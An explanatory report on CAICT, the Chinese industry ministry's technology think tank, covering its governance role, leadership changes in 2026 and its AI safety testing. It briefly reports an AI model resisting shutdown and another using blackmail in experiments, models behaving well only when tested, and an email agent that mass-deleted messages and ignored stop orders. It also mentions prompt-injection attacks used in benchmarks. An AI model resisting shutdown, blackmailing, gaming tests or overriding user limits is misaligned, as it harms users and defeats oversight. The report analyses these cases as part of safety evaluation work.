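# The leadership of CAICT, the Chinese industry ministry's technology think tank, and its work on AI safety

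## What is CAICT, and where does it stand in Chinese AI governance?

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (中国信息通信研究院), or CAICT, is a state research institute in Beijing under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Its staff write policy studies, help the ministry draft plans and rules, prepare technical standards, and test products from mobile phones to large AI models. CAICT also leads a large national alliance of AI companies. It is one of eight founding members of the network that represents China among the world's AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that study and test advanced AI for serious risks.

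The institute began in 1957 as the academy of the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications. It became the Telecommunications Research Institute of the Ministry of Information Industry in 1998, and MIIT replaced that ministry in its name in 2008, according to a member profile at the Enterprise Ethereum Alliance, a blockchain industry group. It appears in older English sources as the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research, or CATR.

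CAICT's 2021 guide to its services, *产品服务导册*, describes the institute as a research "public institution" (事业单位) directly under MIIT. A public institution is a state body that provides services but is not a government department. CAICT can therefore be very close to power without holding much of it. The ministry issues the rules and grants the licences, and CAICT does much of the work behind them.

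### What CAICT decides and what it only advises

Policy research has the least legal force of CAICT's functions, because its white papers are not binding. According to DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), a profile from a Stanford-based project on Chinese technology policy, CAICT's leaders write articles that give MIIT's view of an industry, and its white papers help the ministry assert a role in fields where several parts of the party-state compete. The papers are still useful evidence of what people near the ministry are thinking. In November 2023, for instance, CAICT published a "blue paper" on the governance of large models. It covers sexist stereotypes, AI-assisted cyberattacks, and some researchers' warning that powerful models could surpass human intelligence and become "the dominant force on Earth".

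CAICT gets closer to binding rules when it helps draft government documents. By its own count, it took a leading part in helping to draft 17 national-level and 112 ministry-level documents between 2013 and mid-2021. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued nine of the 17. CAICT also lists the State Council's AI development plan and MIIT's three-year AI action plan among the policies it supported, and DigiChina says CAICT experts contributed to the Cybersecurity Law. The count doesn't show how much of CAICT's wording survived, and any authority these texts have comes from the bodies that issued them.

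In December 2024 MIIT set up an AI standards committee, MIIT/TC1, with 41 members. They include managers from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, according to TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024). The founding plan, MIIT's *工业和信息化部人工智能标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, places the secretariat at CAICT, which must provide its working conditions and funding. The committee's remit includes standards for identifying and preventing AI risks, for safety governance and for ethics. The secretariat handles the daily work of moving drafts forward but does not vote standards into force.

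By 30 December 2025, CAICT's committee had more than 800 member organisations and eight working groups, according to *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. By then, 88 standards had passed working-group review and another 52 were awaiting approval from MIIT, which makes the final decision. An older national committee, SAC/SC42, also writes AI standards. It answers to the market regulator and had produced more than 80 standards by mid-2025, and SESEC thinks the two committees may compete. CAICT experts also sit on working groups of a third body, TC260, which writes cybersecurity standards and has issued its own framework for AI risks.

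CAICT's real regulatory weight lies in testing, at least in telecommunications. Under a State Council regulation of 2000, no manufacturer may connect a phone, base station or router to China's public networks without a network access licence. *Introduction of Telecommunications Equipment Network Access License (NAL)* (Wang, 2018), by a department director at the certification centre that CAICT runs, describes the procedure. The manufacturer submits nine documents, including a test report. The centre has five days to accept the file or ask for what is missing. A bureau of MIIT then has 60 days to grant or refuse the licence, which lasts three years. In October 2017 about 1,800 manufacturers held some 14,000 valid licences.

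So even here the ministry decides. But a company that wants to sell phones in China must go through the process, which starts at CAICT's centre. CAICT has a similar role in two other compulsory schemes. CNCA's *国家认监委关于部分强制性产品认证指定实验室信息变更的公告* (2017), a notice from the national certification regulator, lists CAICT's laboratories, which trade as China Telecommunication Technology Labs, as a designated laboratory for the mandatory certification of audio-visual, computing and telecoms equipment. DigiChina also lists CAICT among the third-party organisations certified to take part in cybersecurity reviews of network products.

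CAICT's tests of AI models have no such legal backing, and companies enter them by choice. Several experts told Elmgren and Guest (*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, 2024) that companies do so largely for commercial reasons, since they can show a good score to potential customers. CAICT has evaluated AI systems since 2018, partly through an MIIT "key laboratory" on its premises. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers themselves to evaluate their systems, chiefly for politically sensitive content. MIIT shares the regulation of AI with other agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Science and Technology.

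### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". It appears in the terms for national security (国家安全) and cybersecurity (网络安全), and also in the term for "AI safety institute". Translators have to pick one meaning or write "safety/security" each time. They pick differently, so the same CAICT test can appear in English as a safety benchmark or a security benchmark.

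In English, "AI safety" has come to suggest harm from the system itself, including loss of human control. A Chinese institute working on *anquan* may mean that, or it may mean leaks of personal data, hacking, or content that the state forbids, and it often covers several of these in one document. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out that CAICT published a framework for AI *anquan* in 2018, before the present AI safety community had taken shape. *Anquan* is also a political term, because balancing it with development is one of Xi Jinping's core messages. Elmgren and Guest note that Chinese policymakers often use "controllable" (可控) for the state's sovereign control over AI, and only sometimes for the technical control of a system. It is therefore safer to check what a given standard or test covers before concluding anything from its title.

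### The industry alliance

CAICT reaches companies mostly through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (中国人工智能产业发展联盟), or AIIA. CAICT set up the alliance in the late 2010s, and by 2019 the AIIA had drafted a joint pledge in which companies promised, in general terms, to keep their systems safe and controllable. A US think tank counted more than 500 members in 2021, most of them large companies that do not specialise in AI. By February 2026 the alliance had 45 working groups and 1,439 members, 337 of which had joined in the previous year, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026).

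Membership on that scale is weak evidence of commitment, since a port operator or an insurer can join for reasons unrelated to frontier models. Hosting the alliance lets CAICT convene its members and set the agenda. At the plenary of 3 February 2026, a CAICT official chaired the opening, another presented the annual report, and the institute's president at the time laid out the year's priorities. These were a national testing platform, a store of high-value applications, closer ties between chip and model developers, help for companies expanding abroad, and stronger self-discipline on security and governance. The last of these concerns safety. MIIT is also closely involved. A senior ministry official spoke at the plenary and asked the alliance to do more to make Chinese industry competitive, and a former MIIT vice minister chairs the alliance's new strategic committee. The alliance has no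 power to punish members.

The AIIA handles safety work through its Safety Governance Committee (安全治理委员会). The committee and CAICT built the AI Safety Benchmark, a recurring test of large models. CAICT and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, also used the committee to collect examples of good practice in managing frontier risks. These include red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), protection of model weights, and policies that tie further development to risk thresholds. In December 2024, 17 companies made voluntary AI Safety Commitments through the AIIA.

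Other parts of the alliance also deal with AI safety. Its policy and law group has discussed a draft AI law, written by legal scholars, that would require safety assessments of "critical AI". Almost all the guiding experts on its ethics group's panel come from universities with close ties to the Chinese military, which foreign partners may want to know before they accept an invitation. In October 2023 the AIIA announced a "Deep Alignment" programme, with CAICT's involvement, to produce a practical guide and tools for aligning general-purpose AI with human values. A year later Elmgren and Guest could find no output from it.

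For CAICT, international cooperation on AI is at least as much about market access as about shared work on risk. This commercial side is clearer in the China-BRICS Artificial Intelligence Development and Cooperation Center, which CAICT has run since July 2024 for cooperation with the BRICS group of emerging economies. The centre launched a committee of enterprises in Shanghai on 27 July 2025, and China Daily's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025) describes the committee's first product, which a CAICT vice president presented, as a framework to guide AI companies' expansion abroad.

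### A counterpart to the AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States founded the first AI safety institutes in late 2023. China had none for more than a year, so foreign governments had no obvious Chinese counterpart to talk to. In a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, published in October 2024, Elmgren and Guest searched open sources for government-linked Chinese bodies doing similar work to the British and American institutes. CAICT was one of five they judged most promising.

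They found that CAICT did some work in all three functions they examined: technical research and evaluations, standards, and international cooperation. They specifically recommended engaging it on evaluations. CAICT already ran a large testing platform with a safety component, and Chinese developers were using it. Its publications on large models showed some concern about loss of control, and its leadership of the AIIA probably gave it considerable influence over the industry. For standards they preferred TC260, and for international cooperation they pointed to three other institutions, including a policy institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They also cautioned that CAICT's 2021 "trustworthy AI" evaluations seemed to have limited relevance to safety, and that a Chinese state body may define "public order and morality", one of its test categories, quite differently from a democratic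 government.

China named its own counterpart four months later, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which held its launch event in Paris on 11 February 2025, alongside the AI Action Summit. It is a network of existing institutions, with eight founding members: Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT, and the China Center for Information Industry Development, which is another MIIT body. "Safety" comes before "development" in the association's English name but after it in the Chinese one. IAPS has since added a note to its *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* saying that CnAISDA is now the official counterpart.

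The network is centred on Tsinghua University, which is home to its address and telephone number and to several of its best-known figures, including Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who has warned publicly that AI could eliminate humanity. CAICT is one of three members with a substantial record of testing AI models. It also has direct ties to MIIT and brings in the AIIA's companies. At the launch, a CAICT vice president offered the industry's safety commitments and the AI Safety Benchmark as proof that China was acting on AI risk, according to *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), an account by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which helped to organise the event.

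### How much CnAISDA matters inside China

It is unclear whether any of this changes policy within China. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the fullest study, *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), in which Singer, Elmgren and Guest found that CnAISDA was designed to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test models itself, and it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its website existed only in English, which would be odd for a body with a domestic mission. They suspected that China's leadership backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions, while its priority at home was growth through AI. They expected any real impact to come through the member institutions, whose standing the launch had raised.

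Singer and colleagues argue for taking the network seriously partly because some of CnAISDA's leading figures have warned of catastrophic risk for years and also advise the government. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, for example, is an adviser to the State Council. They also point to official language. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Singer and colleagues read this as a sign that the group around CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership. That is possible, but the timing alone doesn't show it, because officials could have reached the same language by other routes. The evidence for the network's official status is firmer, since an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency, has publicly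 confirmed that the government backs it.

Singer and colleagues had proposed their own test, the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and the result was mixed. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, their commentary in AI Frontiers that autumn, reports that CnAISDA hosted well-attended panels and reissued the AIIA's commitments under its own name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek had signed the first version but not the second. Singer and colleagues concluded that the network had so far taken little substantive action on global-scale risks and still lacked staff and money.

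CnAISDA was still doing similar work in 2026. On 18 July it held a closed-door evening event on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure at the World AI Conference. More than 70 people took part, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore. The talks covered evaluation methods, mutual recognition of safety standards and the role of AI safety institutes, all close to CAICT's own work. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) lists CAICT among CnAISDA's founding institutions and does not indicate that any of them has left. But CAICT did not co-host the event, and all the speakers named in the document came from Tsinghua or the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

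## Who leads CAICT and its AI work?

Yu Xiaohui, CAICT's longtime president, left for the industry ministry (MIIT) in September 2026, and it isn't publicly clear who has replaced him. He was still CAICT's president on 24 July, when he spoke at an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Chengdu. On 20 September the state news agency Xinhua reported that the State Council had appointed him a vice minister of MIIT. On 26 November he addressed the country's telecoms regulators in Hefei as a vice minister and a member of MIIT's Party group, the small group of officials who run the ministry.

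Yu's appointment was one of eight made together, including new officials for agriculture, trade talks, financial regulation and the state tobacco monopoly. The notice gave no reasons, and there is little basis for reading his appointment as a reward for work on AI safety or a sign that the ministry will soon take the subject more seriously. His reported appearances since then have been at telecoms events: a trade fair, the regulators' meeting and a contest for emergency communications crews. This suggests that he oversees telecoms, which would suit his background. It is not known whether he also oversees AI or CAICT itself.

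News searches on 6 December 2026 found no named successor or acting head, though CAICT could have filled the post without attracting press coverage. One machine-translated item names Zhang Li as the head of CAICT, but this appears to be a mix-up with the China Center for Information Industry Development, the other MIIT body in CnAISDA.

Wang Zhiqin, a vice president of CAICT, continued to appear in public through the autumn. Wang leads the IMT-2030 Promotion Group, which coordinates Chinese work on 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. *6G研发进入关键窗口期* (张, 2026) quotes Wang as vice president at a press briefing on 4 November. A news flash, 第一财经's *中国信通院王志勤：6G将与AI双向赋能* (2026), gives Wang the same title on 24 November, when a 6G conference opened in Shanghai. Neither report describes Wang as acting president.

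### Three presidents and their next jobs

Yu made his career in telecoms research. ITU's *YU Xiaohui*, a 2014 workshop biography on the website of the UN's telecoms agency, introduces him as chief engineer of CATR, as CAICT was then known in English. By then he had spent more than 23 years researching industry strategy, policy, planning and network technology. His recent subjects were broadband planning, the mobile internet, the internet of things and smart cities. AI wasn't among them, which is unsurprising for 2014. He also led the Chinese experts in a joint project with the European Union on green cities. By the time he left, he had been CAICT's president and deputy Party secretary, according to the short official CV that accompanied his promotion. He was also a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body.

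His two predecessors had similar backgrounds. Cao Shumin studied electromagnetic fields and microwave technology, joined a telecoms research institute under the old posts ministry in 1992, and became president of CAICT's predecessor in April 2011. She kept the job when the institute took its present name in 2014. As president she led the national groups that promoted 4G and then 5G. The Boao Forum for Asia's speaker profile *CAO Shumin* (March 2016) still lists her as CAICT's president and as chair of the 5G group.

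Liu Duo took over as president the same year. She had studied radio engineering at Tsinghua and acoustics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and had been a vice president of the institute from 2011 to 2015, according to ITU's *Liu Duo*. While president, she chaired the national alliance for the industrial internet (networked factories and equipment).

All three later took government posts. Cao left in August 2016 for Yingtan, a city in Jiangxi province, where she became mayor and then, in January 2017, Party secretary. In December 2017 she became Party secretary of Beihang University in Beijing, and in December 2021 a deputy head of the Cyberspace Administration. Since May 2023 she has run the National Radio and Television Administration, with the rank of full minister.

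Liu became a vice mayor of Shanghai, a post equal in rank to vice minister. According to an early profile by the Shanghai Municipal Government, she was in charge of science and technology, the environment and the city's plan to become a centre of innovation. By November 2023 she was also responsible for culture, tourism, data and the city's digital transformation, according to the government's *Vice Mayor:Liu Duo* (2023). Whether she still holds the post in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

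The presidency seems to be a good route to high office, though three careers are a small sample. Cao's rise may owe as much to her own standing as to the job. She became an alternate member of the Party's Central Committee in November 2012, while she was running the institute, and she held posts in a provincial city and at a university before reaching ministerial rank. Yu was the only one of the three to move straight into the ministry above CAICT. The ministry commissions much of CAICT's work, and it now has an official who knows the institute's staff and methods from the inside.

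Each of the three had also held a senior technical or management post at the institute before becoming president. If the ministry follows this pattern, the next president will be someone already at CAICT, and the vice presidents are the obvious candidates. Wang's leadership of the 6G group resembles Cao's role in 5G, but that is not evidence that Wang has the job.

### The president and the Party secretary

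Yu was president and deputy Party secretary, which implies that CAICT had another top leader, the Party secretary. Yu's CV doesn't name that person.

In Chinese state institutions, the Party secretary generally leads the Party committee, which handles political direction, discipline and senior appointments. The president runs the professional and administrative work and usually represents the institution in public. A president who belongs to the Party often sits on the committee as deputy secretary, as Yu did, so the two jobs overlap on large decisions. Which of the two has more influence varies. In city government the secretary is clearly senior, so Cao's move from mayor to Party secretary in Yingtan was a promotion. In a technical institute, a president with deep expertise may have more influence than the formal ranking suggests.

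How CAICT divides the work between its president and its Party secretary is not known. Because it has both, a change of president need not leave the institute without a leader. If the Party secretary stayed on in September, CAICT had a senior official in place throughout the succession. The arrangement also means that foreign visitors who meet only the president may not have met everyone whose agreement they need.

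### The officials who handle AI

Wei Kai, director of CAICT's AI research institute (人工智能研究所), is the main figure in its AI work below the top posts. His post is also the best confirmed. A news item of 13 September 2026 gives him that title and reports that he led a delegation to AsiaInfo Security, a Chinese cybersecurity company. The two sides discussed AI industry trends, the development of AI capabilities from hardware to applications, and "security governance", and agreed to cooperate in several areas.

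The item relays the company's own announcement, and the "broad consensus" it reports is standard company language after such a visit. It is good evidence of Wei Kai's job but poor evidence of his opinions. His views on AI risk and on how strictly the state should regulate AI remain unclear, and CAICT's white papers should not be read as stating them, because they are institutional products.

Outside analysts have named Wei Liang (not to be confused with Wei Kai), a CAICT vice president, in connection with CnAISDA. Unlike the head of a unit, a vice president can speak for the whole institute, which is useful in a network built largely to represent China abroad. Hu Naying does more detailed work on safety governance at both CAICT and the AIIA. This double role is typical of CAICT, where the same staff can help design a test or a pledge and then bring it to the companies in the alliance. Neither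 Wei Liang's post nor Hu's is confirmed for late 2026, and a new president could reassign both. Anyone approaching CAICT about AI safety would do best to start with Wei Kai's institute and check the other names before contacting them.

Wang Zhiqin's work on networks also involves AI. At the November briefing, Wang argued that the important addition in 6G would be connections among AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. People might then have an agent do much of what they now do by touching a phone's screen, and companies are already experimenting with new kinds of device. Wang expects the first international 6G standard in the first half of 2029 and networks ready for commercial use around 2030. Agents are therefore becoming part of the work of CAICT's telecoms staff as well as its AI specialists, though Wang's reported remarks were about demand and new products and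 didn't address what happens when agents go wrong.

### Yu's public statements on AI

Yu has spoken about AI both as CAICT's president and as a vice minister. He was a state official in both roles, and none of his 2026 statements is clearly a personal opinion. His statements from before September are the better guide to his own emphasis, because he has spoken for the ministry since then.

His most direct remark on risk came in March 2026 at the Boao Forum, an annual conference of political and business leaders on the island of Hainan, where he called for stronger security in AI models and agents. Because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", he could have meant keeping hackers out of an agent, keeping the agent within its instructions, or both. A month earlier, Yu had put self-discipline on security among the AIIA's priorities for the year.

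The APEC meeting that MIIT hosted in Chengdu in July was entirely about development. Yu presented a collection of cases from around the region in which AI and other digital technology had helped industry or the public. One was an Indonesian cloud platform that pools different kinds of chips so that small companies can rent computing power and pay only for what they use. Another was a Siemens factory in Chengdu that saves more than 850,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year with an AI energy management system. In a third, the Chinese company iFlytek uses AI to bring better medical care to local clinics.

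Yu argued that AI can narrow the gaps between regions and social groups, and that digital technology should become a global public good. He promised to carry out the meeting's Chengdu Declaration and the Global Development Initiative, a foreign policy programme of Xi Jinping's. The newspaper account of the speech contains nothing on AI risk, partly because the occasion was the launch of a book of success stories. Still, the speech shows how closely Yu kept to official policy even before he joined the ministry.

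As vice minister, CAICT's former president has had to speak more about infrastructure. At the telecoms trade fair in Beijing on 23 September, he urged the industry to combine AI with communications and to study in advance how AI will transform the networks. He called the new five-year plan period, which runs to 2030, a "key window" for securing China's lead in telecoms. He also wanted faster research on AI, quantum technology and 6G, more cooperation on international standards, and an active role for China in global digital governance.

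China had 2,185 exaflops of computing capacity for AI in July 2026 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second), and the industry's five-year plan aims for 9,800 by 2030, about four and a half times as much. As part of this programme, CAICT led the preparations for a new optical network research group, under the guidance of an MIIT department. The group announced its formation at the same fair, and its core members include Huawei, ZTE and the big state carriers.

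Safety featured more prominently at the regulators' meeting in Hefei in November. The ministry's summary describes AI as a "key technical variable" that the industry must fully understand, and security as the line it must hold. It calls for networks that are secure by design, smarter defences against attack, better supervision of data security and more work against fraud. It also tells officials to learn more about AI. The summary attributes all of this to the meeting rather than to Yu personally, so it is best read as ministry policy. It covers the familiar concerns of a telecoms regulator, such as intrusions, leaks and scams, but doesn't mention loss of control over advanced AI.

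## How does CAICT test AI systems, and what has it found?

CAICT mainly tests whether AI models produce forbidden content, leak data or give false answers, and how easily users can trick them. Since 2025 it has also tested coding models and AI agents, and it has found serious weaknesses in Chinese models. But it has published little testing for the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, and it rarely names the models that do badly.

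### From "Trustworthy AI" to a certificate

"Trustworthy AI" is CAICT's label for its standards and tests of whether AI systems are reliable, controllable, fair and secure. CAICT published a white paper on the subject in 2021 and drew on it for a January 2026 report on AI safety governance. In that report, CAICT concedes that developers find it hard to put abstract principles into practice. Standards help by breaking a broad property into things an assessor can check. For instance, CAICT is leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risk that sets requirements for a company's organisation, processes and risk controls.

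CAICT then invites companies to have their products assessed. A typical notice, for AI customer-service platforms, asked companies to register by 30 June 2026 and presented the assessment as a way to improve products and compare them with others. The 2026 safety round is similar. Companies register, CAICT tests their products in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publicises the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. ChinAI is a newsletter by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI. It is unclear how much companies pay to take part.

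Many of CAICT's AI tests have little to do with safety. In October 2026, for example, it launched a test of marketing agents' abilities. Its main platform for testing large models, Fangsheng (方升), covers both general ability and safety. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the safety part checks a model's output for gender bias, violence and offences against "public order and morality". A CAICT certificate can therefore mean that a model resists attacks, or only that a product does its job well.

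### How the AI Safety Benchmark works

CAICT's main safety test is the AI Safety Benchmark, which it launched through the AIIA with more than 30 organisations. By CAICT's count, the benchmark has more than a million test items and covers over 30 types of risk in three areas: "bottom lines and red lines" (which CAICT elsewhere calls content security), data security and social ethics.

The benchmark also uses more than 20 methods of attack, because a model may refuse a plain request for something harmful but comply when the user disguises it. The methods include misleading wording and prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions that override the model's own. These attacks make the test more realistic, since people who want forbidden output usually keep trying after a refusal.

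The scoring is much less clear. In its January 2026 report, CAICT doesn't explain whether people or another AI model judge the answers, how much each area counts towards a total, or what score is good enough. These choices can greatly change a result. For example, a model that leaks personal data but never produces banned content could score well or badly, depending on how much each area counts.

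CAICT is more specific about false answers, which researchers call hallucinations. It recommends checking a model's factual statements against authoritative sources or a database of correct answers, and separately checking for answers that contradict the user's input or an earlier part of the conversation. Shi Lin, who heads the department for safety and embodied AI at CAICT's AI institute, adds another kind of hallucination, in which text and image don't match. Shi attributes hallucinations to the way models write, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. One wrong word can lead to more because the model can't detect the error.

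### What the rounds have found

CAICT released the first results from its benchmark in April 2024. That round was fairly broad and included questions on an AI's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". CAICT then released new results every quarter. For the last quarter of 2024, it tested seven language models and nine multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, against various attacks. One of the nine came from DeepSeek. The update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucinations. Ding found in ChinAI's *Abandoned?* that CAICT did not publicly say which companies received which scores, and concluded that the benchmark was shrinking.

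He later withdrew the second point because he had missed a detailed test of coding models in July 2025. CAICT built risky requests around pieces of code from open-source projects and added attack prompts. The set has more than 15,000 items and covers nine programming languages, 14 kinds of task and 13 attack methods, with an average of about nine items for each possible combination.

CAICT ran the test on 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high, according to ChinAI. Even without a grade for each model, we can tell that at least five of the 11 rated medium or high were Alibaba's, because the other two companies had only six models between them. We can't tell whether any of DeepSeek's or Zhipu's models were rated medium or high, since either company's models could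 all be among the four that did best.

CAICT also reports high hallucination rates, above 10% for language models and above 30% for multimodal ones. In one set of results, all 15 models exceeded 10%, though their rates varied widely, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Testers often choose questions that models are likely to get wrong, so these rates may overstate how often everyday answers are false.

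CAICT and Ant Group, a financial technology company, tested DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that writes out its thinking before it answers. They found that 6% of its reasoning processes involved sensitive categories. CAICT called this a new type of content risk. A company that filters only the final answer could miss it.

CAICT also found that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content 200% more often under attack, or at three times the earlier rate. That could be a rise from 5 harmful answers per 100 attacks to 15, or from 1 per 1,000 to 3, so the figure is of little use for judging the danger without the starting rate.

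In 2025 CAICT reorganised the benchmark into five parts: content, protection, application, scenario and "frontier". The 2026 assessments extend well beyond chatbots to the security of coding models, the trustworthiness of platforms for developing models, AI smartphones, and how much coding an AI system can do on its own. The last could become useful evidence about autonomy, though CAICT lists it under infrastructure.

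### How much of this concerns severe risks?

Only a small part of the benchmark seems to concern severe risks. CAICT's January 2026 report doesn't break down the million items by topic, so the exact share can't be calculated, but the original three areas were mostly about content, data and ethics. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) similarly describes the 2024 version as mostly ordinary content questions, with a few on more advanced risks, including hostility to humanity and hazardous chemicals.

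In its survey of testing around the world, CAICT itself places the AI Safety Benchmark under content security. The survey has a separate heading for tests of whether a model is capable enough to cause severe harm, and all the examples there are foreign: the research group METR and an industry forum that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded.

A content test shows whether a model will refuse a request about dangerous chemicals, while a capability test shows how much the model could help someone who got past the refusal. Both are useful, but only a capability test can show that a new model is dangerous in a way that earlier ones weren't. CAICT's coding test comes closest to addressing a severe risk, since attackers can use code to cause real damage. But it measures how models respond to risky requests, not whether they could carry out a serious cyberattack.

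The emphasis on content fits what Chinese regulators require. Under China's testing standard for generative AI, developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) says the process includes safety for users but puts the regime's political security first. CAICT presents its benchmark partly as a way to help companies stay within legal limits, and companies could use it to prepare for the official process.

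The gap exists even though CAICT knows about these risks. Its 2023 blue paper on governing large models discussed loss of control, and several of its 2024 reports covered both loss of control and the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its January 2026 report cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 runs, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84% of runs. The report also recommends ways to catch a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, such as disguising the test as routine work.

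But all of this evidence and most of the methods come from other organisations. CAICT reports no comparable experiments of its own on Chinese models. The new "frontier" part of the benchmark may change this, but the text of the report doesn't explain what that part tests. For now, CAICT's published results are a poor guide to whether Chinese models pose catastrophic risks, though they are more useful for judging whether a model breaks content rules or fails under attack.

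### Tests of AI agents

Control is a more everyday problem with agents, because they can act on a user's accounts and files. In February 2026 a company executive connected an agent called OpenClaw to a personal email account and told it to ask before deleting or archiving anything. During a long task, the agent compressed its record of the conversation, lost that instruction and began deleting emails in bulk. It did not respond immediately to repeated orders to stop, and the executive had to shut down the computer.

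Fu Shan, deputy head of information security at a CAICT laboratory, thinks the deeper problem in this case is that agents have no verifiable identity of their own. If a system can't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's, it can't easily give the agent narrower permissions or undo what the agent did. Fu wants checks on identity, permission and behaviour to continue throughout a task. Such checks would probably have limited the damage in the email case, but they wouldn't have restored the lost instruction.

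CAICT had been preparing for such problems since late 2024, when it and the AIIA held workshops on agent safety, including cyberattacks by agents, and announced plans for assessment norms. On 21 April 2026 CAICT launched its first assessment of agent "skills", which are packaged modules of tools, data or services that connect an agent to the outside world. A travel skill might let an agent search for flights and pay for a ticket.

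The assessment has 15 indicators and more than 70 sub-items, in three groups. "Trustworthy execution" covers whether the skill works and gives the same result when repeated, according to GMT8 Press' *China Information and Communications Research Institute initiates the first batch of credible* (2026). "Controllable invocation" covers how agents call on the skill, and "reliable compliance" covers rules and security. The assessment responds to problems including high costs and poor scheduling as well as unclear boundaries and security flaws, so it partly tests product quality.

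It also tests a component, and a component that works correctly can still do harm. In the email case, the delete function presumably worked as intended, and the failure was in the agent that kept using it. CAICT therefore needs to test whole agents too, on long tasks where they might lose track of their instructions.

CAICT has begun to assess whole products. At a Beijing forum it co-hosted on 8 July 2026, it released the first results of a security assessment for business agents similar to OpenClaw, along with a register of agents that had passed a trust evaluation. One product from Unisound, a Chinese AI company, passed the security assessment, and another entered the register. Unisound's publicity mentions audit trails and a restricted environment in which the agent runs, but not a score or how many products failed. The Chinese bank CITIC Baixin advertised its agent platform as the only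 one in the first batch to pass a particular test, according to 中金在线's *从“会回答”走向“会执行”，中信百信银行Orange智能体平台构建企业级安全底座* (2026). Customers can't tell how impressive that is without the pass mark or the list of applicants.

### Is CAICT independent enough?

CAICT advises the ministry, promotes the AI industry and tests the industry's products, so it has reasons to avoid embarrassing the companies it tests. In its January 2026 report, CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, among others, for guidance and support. Alibaba also supplied most of the models in the 2025 coding test. In November 2026, CAICT joined Huawei, Tencent, Ant, Alibaba and others in launching a self-discipline pact for agents. At the same event, Unisound, which passed the July assessment, became a founding member of a CAICT-backed open-source community.

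None of this proves that CAICT changed a result. The coding test is some evidence that it didn't, since CAICT rated most of the models medium or high risk and named the developers. Its choice of partners can still create conflicts of interest. Ant, which helped test DeepSeek's R1, is an affiliate of Alibaba, which competes with DeepSeek.

CAICT is also close to the state. Its safety governance report was written by four people with ties to CAICT, the AIIA, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, as ChinAI noted. This closeness may help CAICT's findings reach policymakers, but it also makes CAICT unlikely to criticize the state's priorities, such as the share of a safety test given to political content.

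The bigger weakness is that outsiders can't check the results. CAICT publishes the number of test items, the broad risk categories and many overall findings, but its January 2026 report contains no scoring formula or set of questions that another laboratory could run. Keeping some questions private is reasonable, because developers could otherwise train their models on the answers. But this doesn't justify hiding the scoring rules or the names of models that did badly. The public record makes the industry look safer than it is, because companies can advertise a pass while failures stay anonymous.

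CAICT's main defence is that nobody can assess large models properly without the industry's help. It argues that companies vary in their ability to test their own models, that China lacks shared, authoritative tests, and that different institutions' results are hard to compare. A joint benchmark could solve these problems. CAICT also proposes using outside organisations and controlled trials to check what companies disclose about their safety work. It is building a database where security companies and independent hackers can report flaws in AI systems.

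When Ding checked three Chinese safety benchmarks in 2025, only CAICT was still updating its benchmark regularly. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had last updated its benchmark's code page in December 2023, and a private group called SuperCLUE had added no new models to its own since January 2024. ChinAI gives CAICT's work with the AIIA as one reason for the difference, because the alliance brings in companies. A more independent tester might have had fewer models to test.

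Still, a government body can publish named results. In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with mixed results on safeguards and security. CAISI has its own interests when it judges a Chinese competitor. It didn't need Z.ai's cooperation, because anyone can download the model. CAICT could also test the many openly available Chinese models and publish named results, without waiting for companies to register.

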